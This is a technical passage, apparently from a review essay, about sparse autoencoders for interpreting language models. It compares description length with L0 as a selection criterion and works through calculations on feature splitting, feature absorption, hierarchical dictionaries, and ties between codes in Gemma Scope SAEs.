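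Let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the probabilities of the concepts and $q$ the probability that both occur. With two latents, L0 is $p_A+p_B$. With three, it is $p_A+p_B-q$, because one latent fires where two did before. L0 therefore favours the third latent if the concepts ever occur together. The description lengths, with $h$ as the entropy of an on-off latent, are

$$\mathrm{DL}_2=h(p_A)+h(p_B),\qquad \mathrm{DL}_3=h(p_A-q)+h(p_B-q)+h(q)$$

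Ayonrinde and colleagues plot which one is shorter for equally common concepts. The following numbers come from their formulas, for concepts that each occur on 10% of inputs. The last column gives the entropy of the whole code, which they do not consider.

| Correlation of A and B | Inputs with both | L0, two or three latents | Bits, two latents | Bits, three latents | Bits, best joint code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
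| 0 | 1.0% | 0.200 or 0.190 | 0.938 | 0.954 | 0.938 |
| 0.16 | 2.4% | 0.200 or 0.176 | 0.938 | 0.938 | 0.924 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 0.200 or 0.145 | 0.938 | 0.837 | 0.826 |

If the concepts are independent, two latents have the shorter code. The break-even correlation is about 0.16, and beyond it three latents are shorter.

For rarer concepts, the break-even point follows a simple rule. Each firing of the third latent adds about $\log_2(e/q)$ bits, and dropping the firings of A and B saves about $\log_2(1/p_A)+\log_2(1/p_B)$. The third latent therefore shortens the code if

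$$q > e\,p_A\,p_B$$

which means that the concepts occur together more than about 2.7 times as often as chance. For two concepts that each occur on 1% of inputs, a correlation of only 0.017 is enough. The forum version puts the threshold roughly at a correlation equal to $p_A$, while this calculation makes it about 1.7 times as high.

Most latents in a language-model SAE fire far less often than that, and concepts from the same topic probably occur together well over 2.7 times as often as they would by chance. The same rule applies to larger combinations. Suppose four of Einstein's parts each occur on 1% of tokens, and Einstein occurs on one token in 100,000, which is 1,000 times as often as the four parts would occur together by chance. A latent for Einstein adds about 18 bits each time it fires but saves about 26.5 bits on the parts, so the criterion favours it.

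### Why the two codes differ in length

Both dictionaries distinguish the same four cases, so each code determines the other. The best joint code is therefore equally long for both, and the preference comes entirely from coding the latents separately. At a correlation of 0.5, separate coding of two latents takes 0.112 bits more than joint coding, because B is more likely where A is present. With three latents, the excess is only 0.011 bits and arises because no two of them can fire together. At zero correlation, the excess is zero with two latents and 0.016 bits with three.

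The linear decoder matters here because it rules out some other recodings. At a correlation of 0.5, one latent for A and another for "exactly one of A and B" would take 0.905 bits, less than one latent each for A and B. But no pair of directions for these latents would add up to the right activation in all four cases, so the receiver would need a nonlinear decoder. Ayonrinde and colleagues reject nonlinear decoders, even though they could compress further, because interpreting one latent might then require knowing the others.

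Splitting can also shorten the code when concepts are independent. In the earlier example of red and blue squares and circles, separate coding takes fewer bits with one latent per combination. Colour is independent of shape, but the latents for red and blue are not independent of each other, since a red object cannot also be blue. Adding a latent for blue squares alone would lengthen the code, but replacing all four latents with one per combination shortens it. A search that adds latents one at a time could miss the shorter code, so the result may depend on the search method.

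Training can also discourage such combinations directly. *MetaSAEs* (2026) adds a penalty for latents that a second SAE can break down into others. With L0 fixed at 64, its latents occurred together less often than those of an ordinary SAE, and their automatically generated explanations scored better, but the reconstruction error was 9.3% higher. To meet a fixed error tolerance, the SAE would need more active latents, so its code could be longer even though its latents are closer to independent.

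### Adding strengths

Real latents also have strengths, which change the result of the toy case. Suppose encoding each active latent's strength takes 7 bits, and A and B always have the same strength when they occur together. The latent for the pair then needs one strength instead of two. At zero correlation this saves 0.07 bits per input, more than the 0.016 bits that the third latent adds to the support. Three latents now take 2.284 bits and two take 2.338, so the criterion favours splitting even for independent concepts. A 2-bit strength would be enough to reverse the preference. With 7 bits, the criterion favours two latents only if the concepts occur together less than about 3% as often as they would by chance.

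Separate coding again causes this preference. If the two strengths always match, a joint code would send their common value once, whichever dictionary the sender uses.

If the strengths of A and B vary independently, the third latent's single strength cannot reproduce a strong A with a weak B. The third latent therefore cannot replace the pair, and adding it does not shorten the description.

A loose tolerance weakens this protection. Suppose the strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the two directions are perpendicular. If the combined latent replaces the pair, the error on inputs with both concepts is 12.5% of their average squared length. At zero correlation, one input in 100 contains both, so the error over all inputs is 1.25%. A tolerance of a few percent would allow the replacement, and the criterion could favor it because only one strength would have to be coded instead of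 two.

### The letter P again

Dozens of latents for the letter P can arise in two ways, which the criterion scores differently. Suppose P occurs on 1% of tokens and 30 equally common latents replace a single one, all with the same direction. One of them fires whenever the single latent would have, so L0 stays the same despite the redundancy. But the description length rises from 0.081 to 0.130 bits per token, or about 5 bits for each P, because the sender now has to specify which of the 30 fired.

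Latents for the letter P "in different contexts" may also contain the direction of the context, so that one latent represents both the letter and the context. Suppose every token belongs to one of 30 equally common contexts, independently of whether it contains a P. With one latent for P and one for each context, separate coding takes 6.406 bits per token. If 30 combined latents replace the one for P, it takes 6.407 bits, almost the same. If a single 7-bit strength is also used for both the letter and the context, the combined latents save 0.07 bits per token. At GPT-2's size, sending the 29 additional directions takes about 356,000 bits, so the combined latents shorten the complete message after about 5 million tokens.

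Ayonrinde and colleagues note in the forum version that the rule is stricter if the width is fixed. A combined latent then takes a place that a new concept could have used. The combined latent may shorten the code, but the new concept would probably reduce the error, so the experimenter has to compare the two gains.

The criterion therefore reliably penalises duplicates that add no information. It discourages combined latents when the concepts are purely on or off and occur together little more often than chance. It also discourages them when the concepts' strengths vary independently and the tolerance is strict. When concepts are related, or their strengths rise and fall together, it tends to favour combining them, whether or not the network treats them as a unit. Ayonrinde and colleagues hope that solving undesirable splitting would make one dictionary enough. They suspect that researchers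 want SAEs of several sizes partly because they have come to accept such splitting. Leask and colleagues instead recommend trying several widths and choosing the one that suits the task.

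## Hierarchical concepts and feature absorption

Some concepts occur together because one implies the other. Every bird is an animal, so a text about a bird is also about an animal. Ayonrinde and colleagues use this example to argue that a code can be shorter if it follows the hierarchy of the concepts. In the same example, however, coding the latents separately favours a dictionary whose "animal" latent does not activate on birds, a known defect of SAEs called feature absorption.

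### Animals and birds

Suppose 10% of inputs mention an animal and 2% mention a bird, and each concept is either on or off. An SAE can have an "animal" latent that fires on every animal and a "bird" latent that adds whatever distinguishes birds from other animals. Alternatively, the "animal" latent can fire only on animals that aren't birds, while the "bird" latent's direction includes the animal direction. Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation exactly.

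Ayonrinde and colleagues expect a conventional SAE to learn the version in which the two latents never fire together. They compare it with a tree code, which first reports whether there is an animal and reports whether it is a bird only if there is one. With $p_A$ and $p_B$ as the frequencies of animals and birds, the lengths are

$$\mathrm{DL}_{\text{exclusive}}=h(p_A-p_B)+h(p_B),\qquad \mathrm{DL}_{\text{tree}}=h(p_A)+p_A\,h(p_B/p_A)$$

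They claim that the tree code "is always fewer bits". This is correct for a single pair of on-off concepts, except in trivial cases such as when all animals are birds. The tree code reaches the entropy of the whole code, while coding the two latents separately takes slightly more bits because they never fire together.

Their comparison leaves out a third arrangement, in which both latents fire on birds and the sender codes each one separately. The table below gives calculated lengths for all three arrangements, first for on-off latents and then with 7 more bits for each active latent's strength.

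| Arrangement | L0 | Bits, on-off | Bits, with strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both fire on birds, separate coding | 0.12 | 0.610 | 1.450 |
| "Animal" silent on birds, separate coding | 0.10 | 0.544 | 1.244 |
| Both fire on birds, tree code | 0.12 | 0.541 | 1.381 |

With separate coding, turning off the "animal" feature on bird inputs shortens the on-off code by 11%. It also lowers L0, so the two criteria agree. For on-off concepts, turning off the general feature this way shortens the code whenever the general concept occurs on less than half of all inputs, however rare the specific one is.

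The tree code reverses the preference by only 0.002 bits, and this advantage comes from the code rather than the dictionary. A sender with the exclusive latents could also report first whether either of them fired and then which one, again using 0.541 bits. The tree code therefore removes the reward for silencing "animal" but gives no reason to prefer a latent that fires on all animals.

Sending a separate strength for each active latent undoes the tree's gain. Two latents fire on each bird instead of one, which adds 0.14 bits per input. If each strength takes more than about an eighth of a bit, the exclusive latents need fewer bits again. If the strength of "bird" can always be worked out from the strength of "animal", the sender could leave it out and keep the tree's small advantage. But Ayonrinde and colleagues' formula for the "child" latent accounts only for whether its "parent" is active,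 not how strongly.

The published L0 of the tree is also wrong. Ayonrinde and colleagues give it as $p_A+p_{B|A}$, where $p_{B|A}$ is the probability that an animal is a bird. In this example that would be 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.30. But "bird" fires on 2% of all inputs, so the expected L0 is $p_A+p_B$, or 0.12. The mistake doesn't affect the description lengths, and L0 is still lower for the exclusive latents.

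### Trees with several branches

A tree code can take more bits than separate coding of exclusive latents when a parent has several children. Suppose that another 2% of inputs mention a fish and no input mentions both a bird and a fish. Coding three exclusive latents separately, for birds, fish and other animals, takes 0.610 bits. The tree code takes 0.613 bits if it codes each child separately once the parent is active.

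The tree takes more bits here because its two children exclude each other, and that exclusion matters more once we know an animal is present. The gap is wider with 20 equally common species that together account for all animals. One latent per species then takes 0.908 bits, while the tree with a general "animal" latent takes 1.042 bits.

A better tree code would send a single choice among the children instead of a yes or no for each. That reduces the length to 0.606 bits for birds and fish and 0.901 for the 20 species. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) describes an SAE that suits this code because each active top-level latent runs its own small SAE, which keeps only one child active.

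Suppose a dictionary has 1,024 parent latents with 64 child latents each. Identifying a parent takes 10 bits and identifying one of its children takes 6 more, for a total of 16. Identifying one latent in a flat dictionary, with a latent for each of the 65,536 parent-child combinations, also takes 16 bits. The parent latent therefore adds no bits to the code for the support, and the only extra bits are those that encode its strength.

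### Absorption in language models

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named the defect in *A is for Absorption*. They studied whether SAEs learn latents for the first letter of a word, because the right answer is easy to check. In an SAE with about 16,000 latents for layer 3 of the language model Gemma-2-2B, one latent seems to represent "starts with S". It fires on most such words but not on "short", where another latent, which fires on variants of "short", is active instead.

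The direction of the "short" latent contains a component for "starts with S" that is about a fifth as large as in the main latent. But the "short" latent fires about five times as strongly on this word, so it contributes a similar amount of the letter's direction. When Chanin and colleagues removed this latent's contribution, the model became much worse at naming the first letter of "short". When they first took the letter's component out of the latent's direction, removing the rest had no significant effect. The model was therefore using the first-letter information that the "short" latent had absorbed.

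Someone who inspects the "starts with S" latent by itself is likely to miss this exception. Ayonrinde and colleagues justify separate coding on the grounds that people need to understand latents one at a time. In the animal example, however, separate coding favors a latent whose meaning depends on which other latents are in the dictionary.

In a toy model, the hierarchy causes the problem. The model has four concepts with perpendicular directions, and an SAE with four latents recovers them perfectly when they occur independently. If one concept occurs only where another does, the general concept's latent stops firing on inputs that contain the specific concept, and the specific concept's latent represents both directions. The SAE still recovers the two independent concepts.

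Chanin and colleagues also prove that gradual absorption reduces the penalty that older SAEs place on the sum of strengths. Let $\delta$ be the share of the general direction that the specific latent has taken over. When both concepts are present with strength 1, the specific latent fires with strength 1 and the general one with $1-\delta$, and the reconstruction stays perfect. The average sum of strengths is

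$$p_{\text{both}}\,(2-\delta)+p_{\text{general only}}$$

which falls steadily as $\delta$ rises from 0 to 1.

Description length penalises partial absorption but rewards complete absorption. In the animal example, separate coding takes 0.610 bits without absorption, 0.683 with partial absorption and 0.544 with complete absorption. Partial absorption takes more bits because "animal" then has one strength on birds and another on other animals, and the code has to distinguish them. If $\delta$ is so small that both strengths round to the same value, the length stays at 0.610 bits. L0, by contrast, is the same for every $\delta$ below 1.

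Absorption is often partial when the strengths of concepts vary. Chanin and colleagues let the strength of the general concept fluctuate in their toy model. The general concept's latent then fired weakly on many inputs with both concepts, to correct the fixed amount that the specific latent supplied. It did not fire when the general concept was weak. Under a strict tolerance, description length could favour the clean dictionary. A loose tolerance would allow the SAE to drop the correction and absorb the concept completely.

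To measure how common absorption is, Chanin and colleagues looked for words where a simple classifier could identify the first letter from the activation but the letter's own latents did not fire. They counted a case as absorption if one other latent pointed partly in the letter's direction and had by far the largest effect on the model's spelling. The rate rose as SAEs became wider or sparser, and absorption occurred in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones. They consider the rate an underestimate because it excludes cases where several latents share the absorbed concept or the main latent still fires weakly.

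### Dictionaries that keep the general latent

Researchers responded mostly by changing how SAEs are trained. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* trains several nested dictionaries at once. In its main experiment on Gemma-2-2B, the first 2,048 latents must reconstruct the activation alone, then the first 6,144, and so on up to all 65,536. If "starts with S" is among the first latents and "short" comes later, the general latent has to fire on "short" because the smaller dictionary must reconstruct the activation without the specific one.

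With 40 active latents, the absorption rate was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE. On average, one latent per letter was enough to detect the first letter, while the ordinary SAE spread the information over three. But the share of variance explained fell from 72% to 70%, and training took about 50% longer.

The published comparison doesn't count bits, but its figures allow a rough estimate. Both SAEs have the same width and L0, so the simple bound gives both a code of 920 bits at 7 bits per strength. The ordinary SAE has the smaller error, so selecting by description length at equal error would favour it, even though it has ten times as much absorption. Under the Gaussian formula, the smaller error saves about 115 bits per token at Gemma's 2,304 dimensions. A code that uses the hierarchy would have to save almost 3 bits per active latent to offset this.

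The outcome could change if the tolerance applied to the language model's loss. At larger L0, Matryoshka SAEs had worse reconstructions than the alternatives but did about as little damage to the model's predictions. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* notes that nesting still does not ensure that separate training runs find the same useful latents.

Nesting also doesn't specify which latent is the parent of which. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) assigns each child latent a parent and allows the child to fire only when the parent does. This is close to the tree-shaped decoder that Ayonrinde and colleagues proposed earlier. The latents in each layer of the tree, together with those in all layers above it, must also reconstruct the activation. During training, the method periodically moves dead child latents to parents that fire often or leave a large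 error.

On GPT-2 small, with about 24,000 latents, Tree SAEs had about as little absorption as Matryoshka SAEs and reconstructed activations better than either Matryoshka or TopK SAEs. They also had many dead latents, which Cao and colleagues attribute to the tree's rigidity. Cao and colleagues evaluated the SAEs by L0, reconstruction and several measures of latent quality, so they did not test whether the tree shortens the code.

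Better reconstruction does not by itself prevent absorption. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) extracts hierarchical concepts with matching pursuit, which picks latents one at a time to explain the part of the activation that earlier picks left unexplained. In a comparison by Cao and colleagues, this method gave the best reconstructions but did worse than an ordinary TopK SAE on absorption and splitting.

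A tree can save bits and still be meaningless. Cao and colleagues found a latent for expressions of time, such as "weekdays" and "morning", that was active whenever another latent fired on words like "Republican" and "Democrat". The usual test checks only whether one latent fires wherever the other does, so it would make the political latent a child of the time latent. They also found a latent with no recognisable meaning that fires on 20% of tokens and so passes as the parent of most interpretable latents.

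A tree code would save bits on these pairs as readily as on real hierarchies. If a latent fires on one token in 1,000, and only where the meaningless latent fires, coding it as a child saves about 2.3 bits per firing. Cao and colleagues therefore also require both latents' directions to align with the child's concept, which the bit count doesn't measure.

### When the parent replaces its children

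Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use the word absorption for almost the opposite case. In their model, several children of one parent are active at the same time, for example "apple" and "pear" under "fruit". Each child's direction is the parent's direction plus a part of its own, whose length is $\alpha$. The SAE can use one latent for each of the $k$ active children, or only the parent's latent with strength $k$, which loses the children's own parts. If each active latent adds a penalty $\lambda$ to the squared error, the parent alone has the lower total when

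$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

We can express the fixed penalty per latent, $\lambda$, in bits. With the Gaussian error code and the 21.6 bits per active latent from the GPT-2 example, $\lambda$ is about $30\,\sigma^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the error variance per dimension. For two active children, the parent alone gives a shorter message if $\alpha^2$ is below about $15\,\sigma^2$. Leaving out small differences between children therefore shortens the message, so a code can lose specific concepts as well as general ones.

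Zhang and colleagues compared the formula with TopK SAEs trained on synthetic data. In 12 of 16 settings, the switch occurred within one active latent of the prediction. The other four settings had the largest families, with 16 children, and their dictionaries kept the parent along with the children's own parts.

### Whether general latents return in larger dictionaries

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) dispute that wider SAEs necessarily lose general concepts. They assume that every activation is a sum of at most $K$ directions, called atoms, from a fixed set of $M$. They call $K$ the description length, so their theorems are about the number of active latents, not bits.

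Their uniqueness theorem applies if the data contain every combination of $K$ atoms with sufficiently varied strengths. In that case, no other dictionary of any size can describe all activations exactly with fewer than $K$ active latents, and any dictionary with fewer directions needs at least $2K$ active latents. Using a smaller dictionary with that many more active latents would rarely shorten a code in bits. In the GPT-2 example, doubling the number of active latents would lengthen the simple bound unless the dictionary shrank to 14 latents.

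The concepts "bird" and "animal" don't satisfy the condition, since "bird" never occurs without "animal". For hierarchies, Peng and colleagues prove a separate theorem about families of one parent and two children, where exactly one child is active whenever the parent is. The theorem covers dictionaries that have the right number of active latents and an error within a constant factor of the best possible. If such a dictionary is large enough, it has latents whose firing patterns closely match the parent and both children, at least for families that are common compared with all those the dictionary has no room for.

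The theorem places weaker limits on the latents' directions. A child's latent can subtract part of the parent's direction if the parent's latent fires more strongly to compensate, and both still fire on the right inputs. In the absorption that Chanin and colleagues describe, the child's latent instead adds part of the parent's direction, and the parent's latent fires less strongly. The theorem rules this out by assuming that parent and child vary enough in strength, including cases where the child is stronger than the parent. In those cases, the parent's latent would need a negative strength to correct the sum, which an SAE doesn't allow.

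Peng and colleagues tested the prediction on two models that turn whole texts into vectors, one from Google and one from Nvidia. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents and looked for the single latent that best detected each labelled concept in three hierarchies: word prefixes, cities and species. At every level, the average score was highest with about 65,000 or 131,000 latents.

The general latent for words beginning with "a" disappeared and then returned as the number of latents grew. With 512 latents, one latent fired on at least 88% of the words in each of four groups, such as those beginning with "ab" or "ap". With 2,048 latents, the best general latent fired on all words beginning with "ah" but only 24% to 39% of those in each of the other three groups, because narrower latents fired on the rest instead. With 131,072 latents, a general latent again fired on at least 93% of each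 group, and the groups also had their own separate latents.

They explain this by the number of latents available for a family of concepts, such as the parent "pet" and its children "dog" and "cat". With one latent, it has to cover all pets. With two, it is best to have one for dogs and one for cats, with the "pet" direction included in both latents, so no latent fires on both animals. With three, the dictionary can have one latent for pets in general and one for each animal.

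If each latent is coded separately, counting bits would favour stopping at two latents. When dogs and cats each occur on 5% of inputs and the concepts are either on or off, the two combined latents take 0.573 bits, and adding the general latent raises this to 1.042. A tree code that sends a single choice between dog and cat takes 0.569 bits, only slightly less than the two combined latents. However, if the concepts vary independently in strength, a strict tolerance would still require the third latent.

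Width alone doesn't explain the return of the general latent. Peng and colleagues raised the number of active latents along with the width, from 32 in the smallest SAEs to 128 in the largest. When they allowed the small SAEs 128 active latents, those SAEs no longer lost the general latent. They conclude that too low an L0 may be the main cause of splitting, which fits Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's finding that most published SAEs they checked are too sparse.

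But a higher L0 makes the code longer. At 7 bits per strength, the simple bound is 576 bits for the SAE with 2,048 latents and 3,072 bits for the one with 131,072. Minimizing description length would select the larger dictionary, with its general latents, only if the smaller one could not meet the tolerance.

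## Choosing between several codes for the same activation

A dictionary with overlapping latents, such as "animal" and a "bird" latent that has absorbed it, can describe the same activation in more than one way. *Standard SAEs Might Be Incoherent*, an October 2024 post whose author also worked on the description-length proposal, argues that L0 and error are not always enough to choose between such descriptions, and suggests choosing the one that takes the fewest bits.

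### Two codes for one vector

Researchers explain an activation by combining the verbal labels that a language model or a person has given to the latents active in its code. If two codes decode to the same activation but their active latents have different labels, the activation has two explanations.

The post's example needs three directions, $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3=f_2-\alpha f_1$. A code with strengths (1, 1, 0) decodes to $f_1+f_2$. A code with strengths $(1+\alpha, 0, 1)$ decodes to

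$$(1+\alpha)f_1+(f_2-\alpha f_1)=f_1+f_2$$

Both codes have two active latents and give the same vector, so their L0 and error are equal. The only restriction is $\alpha > -1$, because an ordinary SAE's strengths cannot be negative.

SAE directions normally have length 1, but $f_3 = f_2-\alpha f_1$ usually doesn't. The author suggests choosing $\alpha$ so that it does, but if $f_1$ and $f_2$ have length 1, this works only when $\alpha$ is twice the cosine of the angle between them. Rescaling $f_3$ to length 1 and adjusting its strength to match is simpler, and the two codes then give the same activation for any permitted $\alpha$.

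Two codes can have different labels without contradicting each other. Suppose $\alpha=1$, $f_1$ represents "animal", $f_2$ is the absorbed "bird" latent, and $f_3$ represents only what distinguishes birds from other animals. The first code then contains "animal" and "bird", and the second contains a stronger "animal" and what distinguishes birds, so a reader would learn much the same from either.

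Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove a more general version. They construct a dictionary with two perpendicular directions and two more between them in the same plane. Either pair can produce any vector in the plane, so two encoders can use the same dictionary with equal error and activate different latents. Their proof allows negative strengths. If strengths must be positive, both pairs can produce a vector only when it lies between the two inner directions. They present the theorem as a well-known result in sparse coding, the older field of finding sparse codes for a given dictionary.

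### How often codes tie

According to the post, an activation is likely to have several codes because an SAE has more directions than the activation has dimensions, and because every code within the tolerance is acceptable.

A dictionary with more directions than dimensions does not necessarily produce exact ties. If any $2s$ directions are linearly independent, an activation has at most one exact code with $s$ or fewer active latents. This is a standard result, which *Exact reconstruction of gene regulatory networks using compressive sensing* applies to biology. The difference between two such codes for the same activation has at most $2s$ nonzero entries and decodes to zero. Because the corresponding directions are linearly independent, all of those entries must be zero, so the two codes are identical.

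In the post's example from a real model, the SAE has 78 active latents on average, and the activations have 2,304 entries. Two codes of that size use at most 156 directions, and 156 directions chosen at random in that space would be linearly independent. Exact ties therefore require special arrangements, such as three directions in one plane.

A stricter guarantee depends on the largest overlap between any two directions, $\mu$, measured as the absolute cosine of the angle between them. According to *Double-Layer Compressive Sensing Based Efficient DOA Estimation in WSAN*, a paper on locating signals with sensor networks, a search for the sparsest code recovers the original one if the number of active latents is below

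$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1+\frac{1}{\mu}\right)$$

This guarantee is of little use for SAEs. In any set of 16,384 directions in 2,304 dimensions, some pair has an overlap of at least about 0.019, so the guarantee covers codes with at most 26 active latents. Codes with more active latents may still be unique.

The tolerance lets acceptable codes differ much more. In an ideal dictionary, decoding preserves the length of every difference between two sparse codes. If a reconstruction may miss 7% of the variance, as in the GPT-2 example, it can lie 26% of the activation's typical length away from the target. With such a dictionary, two acceptable codes can then differ by up to 53% of that length if their reconstructions miss in opposite directions.

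The author therefore considers only the codes with the smallest error for a given L0. But L0 takes whole-number values while the error varies continuously, so two codes from a real SAE will almost never have exactly the same error. The usual scores select one of them, but the margin can be tiny, and then a slight change in the activation could change the explanation.

### An example from Gemma Scope

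To show that the problem occurs in practice, the author looked for such a trio in an SAE from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. The SAE encodes activations at layer 16 of the 2-billion-parameter model and has 16,384 latents, according to Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of SAE latents.

Latents 2861, 12998 and 16146 were $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$, with $\alpha$ about 0.01. According to the post, the automatic labels for the first two are about symbols, while the explanation from the first and third is about expressing inability. The author found the example in a few minutes with a simple search on a laptop. He expects that clearer examples exist, and that larger SAEs with more active latents have more of them.

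If $\alpha$ is literally 0.01, the example is much simpler than the argument it illustrates. The direction $f_3$ lies less than 0.6 degrees from $f_2$, and the strength of $f_1$ only changes from 1 to 1.01. Latent 2861 is active in both codes, so its label belongs to both explanations. The remaining difference is that each code uses one of two nearly identical directions, which have different labels. Even without $f_1$, replacing $f_2$ with $f_3$ would change the reconstruction of $f_2$ by only about 0.01% of its squared length.

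The post says the relation holds approximately but doesn't give the size of the mismatch. If the cosine between $f_2$ and $f_3$ were 0.7 instead of almost 1, replacing $f_2$ with the best multiple of $f_3$ would leave 51% of $f_2$'s squared length unexplained, so the two codes would not be tied.

Even if the directions nearly coincide, both labels can be accurate. Automatic labels largely describe the texts on which the encoder activated a latent, and two latents with the same decoder direction can have different encoder weights, so one might fire on symbols and the other on statements of inability. But adding either direction to the activation would affect the rest of the network in nearly the same way, so the labels could not describe two different effects.

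This also weakens the inference that two codes for the same activation give two explanations of it. The author treats the encoder as a convenient way to find codes, not as the standard for which code is correct. But if someone replaces $f_2$ with $f_3$ by hand, $f_3$ becomes active on an input where the encoder did not activate it, and its label may not apply there.

The labels themselves are also uncertain. Neuronpedia shows three automatic labels for latent 2861: one about mathematical symbols, one about currency or country codes, and one about punctuation in program code. Different labels on two latents are therefore weak evidence that the latents represent different concepts.

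### Choosing the less surprising strengths

The proposed remedy is to choose the code whose strengths are more common for its latents, since common strengths take fewer bits. If $f_1$ usually fires with a strength near 1 and rarely near 4, the author would choose the code (1, 1, 0) for $\alpha=3$ because it is shorter than the alternative.

The complete count also includes how often each latent fires. With separate coding, the length of one particular code is

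$$\sum_i \log_2\frac{1}{p_i(z_i)}$$

where $p_i(z_i)$ is the share of inputs on which latent $i$ has the rounded strength $z_i$, zero included. The shortest code is the most probable one if the latents are independent. The rule therefore amounts to guessing which combination of latents occurred, using only how each latent usually behaves.

The following calculation tests the rule for several values of $\alpha$. It assumes that $f_1$ and $f_2$ are perpendicular, that all three directions have length 1, and that all three latents fire equally often, with strengths that follow the same exponential distribution with mean 1. The first code always has two active latents, each with strength 1.

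| $\alpha$ | Strengths in the second code | Their sum | Bits compared with the first code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 and 3.16 | 7.16 | 7.4 more |
| 1 | 2 and 1.41 | 3.41 | 2.0 more |
| 0.01 | 1.01 and 1.00 | 2.01 | 0.01 more |
| −0.5 | 0.5 and 1.12 | 1.62 | 0.6 fewer |

The rule works well for $\alpha=3$, where $f_1$ and $f_3$ point almost opposite ways and the second code consists of two strong latents that mostly cancel. The claim that the two explanations can be arbitrarily far apart relies on large $\alpha$, and the cancelling codes this produces normally take more bits than the alternative. The cancelling pair could still take fewer bits if $f_3$ fired more than about 175 times as often as $f_2$.

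In the Gemma example, the strengths hardly differ, so the rule would mostly choose whichever of the two near-duplicates is more common. If $f_2$ fired on one token in 1,000 and $f_3$ on one in 10,000, choosing $f_2$ would save 3.3 bits. The rule would then choose the symbol latent even in a sentence about inability. Other active latents could indicate which of the two fits the text, but coding each latent separately ignores them.

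### Remaining ties

The author says that description length "generally provides uniqueness", but codes still tie if the competing latents have the same firing rates and strength distributions. Rounding creates more ties because all strengths in the same bin have the same code word.

A more important tie occurs in the earlier example of coloured shapes. Suppose the dictionary has one latent for each combination of colour and shape, whose direction is the sum of the colour's direction and the shape's direction. A scene with a blue square and a red circle then has the same activation as one with a red square and a blue circle. Both codes have two active latents with equal strengths, so they have the same length if all four combinations are equally common.

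Here the explanations do contradict each other, but no rule for choosing codes could identify the right one, because the scenes produce the same activation. If blue squares were more common than the other combinations, the rule would select the first scene every time, even when that was wrong.

The rule also depends partly on which encoder was used. The author argues that we shouldn't prefer a code just because our encoder produced it, since another encoder trained for the same dictionary might produce a different one. But the strengths and firing rates in the formula come from codes that some encoder has already produced.

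Suppose an encoder used $f_2$ for 60% of the activations that either near-duplicate could describe, and $f_3$ for the other 40%. If the latents are otherwise alike, $f_2$ takes 0.58 fewer bits to encode, so the rule selects it every time. If we then measured the firing rates again from the new codes, $f_3$ would never fire. Merging duplicates this way is reasonable, but which latent survives depends on which one the encoder originally used more often.

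### Using the sum of strengths instead

A simpler tie-break is to choose the code with the smallest sum of strengths, known as the L1 norm. In the example with three directions, the first code has the smaller sum when $\alpha$ is positive, unless $f_1$ and $f_2$ coincide. When $\alpha$ is negative, $f_3$ lies between the other two directions and the second code has the smaller sum. This tie-break and the bit count lead to the same choice in every row of the table above.

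One option is to choose the code whose strengths have the smallest sum. The author objects that the usual criteria give no reason to minimise the sum rather than, for example, the sum of squares. This option would also add a third criterion to error and sparsity, whereas description length replaces sparsity and leaves two. In a footnote, he offers a possible justification and leaves readers to judge whether it is convincing. If the meaning of a latent is only approximately linear, the approximation may hold best for small strengths, and a small sum keeps the strengths in that range.

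Description length suggests another justification for breaking ties by L1. If strengths are exponentially distributed with mean $m$, encoding a strength $z$ takes a fixed number of bits plus $1.44\,z/m$. If all latents also have the same firing rate and the same mean strength, the total depends only on L0 and the sum of strengths, so among codes with equal L0, the one with the smallest L1 takes the fewest bits. Minimising the sum of squares would correspond to assuming that strengths follow the positive half of a Gaussian.

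This assumption can help with a tie-break because it doesn't require statistics from an earlier encoder. However, the sum depends on the lengths of the directions. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, explains that doubling a direction's length and halving its strength reduces the sum without changing the reconstruction. Fixing all lengths at 1 solves this. According to the survey, an L1 penalty in training also shrinks the strengths even when the active latents are correct. A tie-break avoids this because it compares only codes with the same reconstruction.

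The author expects "probably nothing dramatic" to follow for people who use SAEs. He thinks they can treat the codes they already have as correct, and hopes that better codes would usually lead to similar explanations. He also cautions that description length may not be the only solution, and that choosing a code well does not ensure that the dictionary is good.

### Fixed and competing dictionaries

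Ayonrinde and colleagues proposed averaging description length over a dataset to select an SAE, while the October 2024 post uses it to choose between codes for one activation in a fixed dictionary. Even if each activation had only one possible code in each dictionary, that would not determine which dictionary to use.

Delisle and Tan give an extreme example in which every activation is a multiple of a single direction $v$. They prove that infinitely many TopK SAEs can reconstruct such data perfectly. In their construction, two latents fire together. Each points partly along $v$ and partly perpendicular to it, and the perpendicular parts cancel. A second SAE can use a different perpendicular direction, so that its active latents point almost at right angles to those of the first.

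Description length helps choose between these codes because a single latent along $v$ needs one strength, while a pair needs two. If each paired latent has a cosine of 0.1 with $v$, both must also fire five times as strongly as the single latent, which adds about 2.3 bits to each strength at the same step width. Two pairs with the same tilt but different sideways directions would still have equal description lengths, both longer than the single latent's.

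In language models, separate training runs also produce different dictionaries. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) recommend that researchers routinely report how well runs agree when they evaluate SAEs.

Nelson and colleagues measured agreement between dictionaries and between codes separately. They trained SAEs that allow negative strengths on synthetic data with 4,096 known directions. They matched the latents of two runs and found an average cosine of about 0.94 between the matched directions. But of all the latents active in either run's code for an input, only 49% were active in both. This share rose to 91% when they used a step-by-step search instead of the encoders to choose the codes, so most of the disagreement came from the encoders rather than from true ties between codes.

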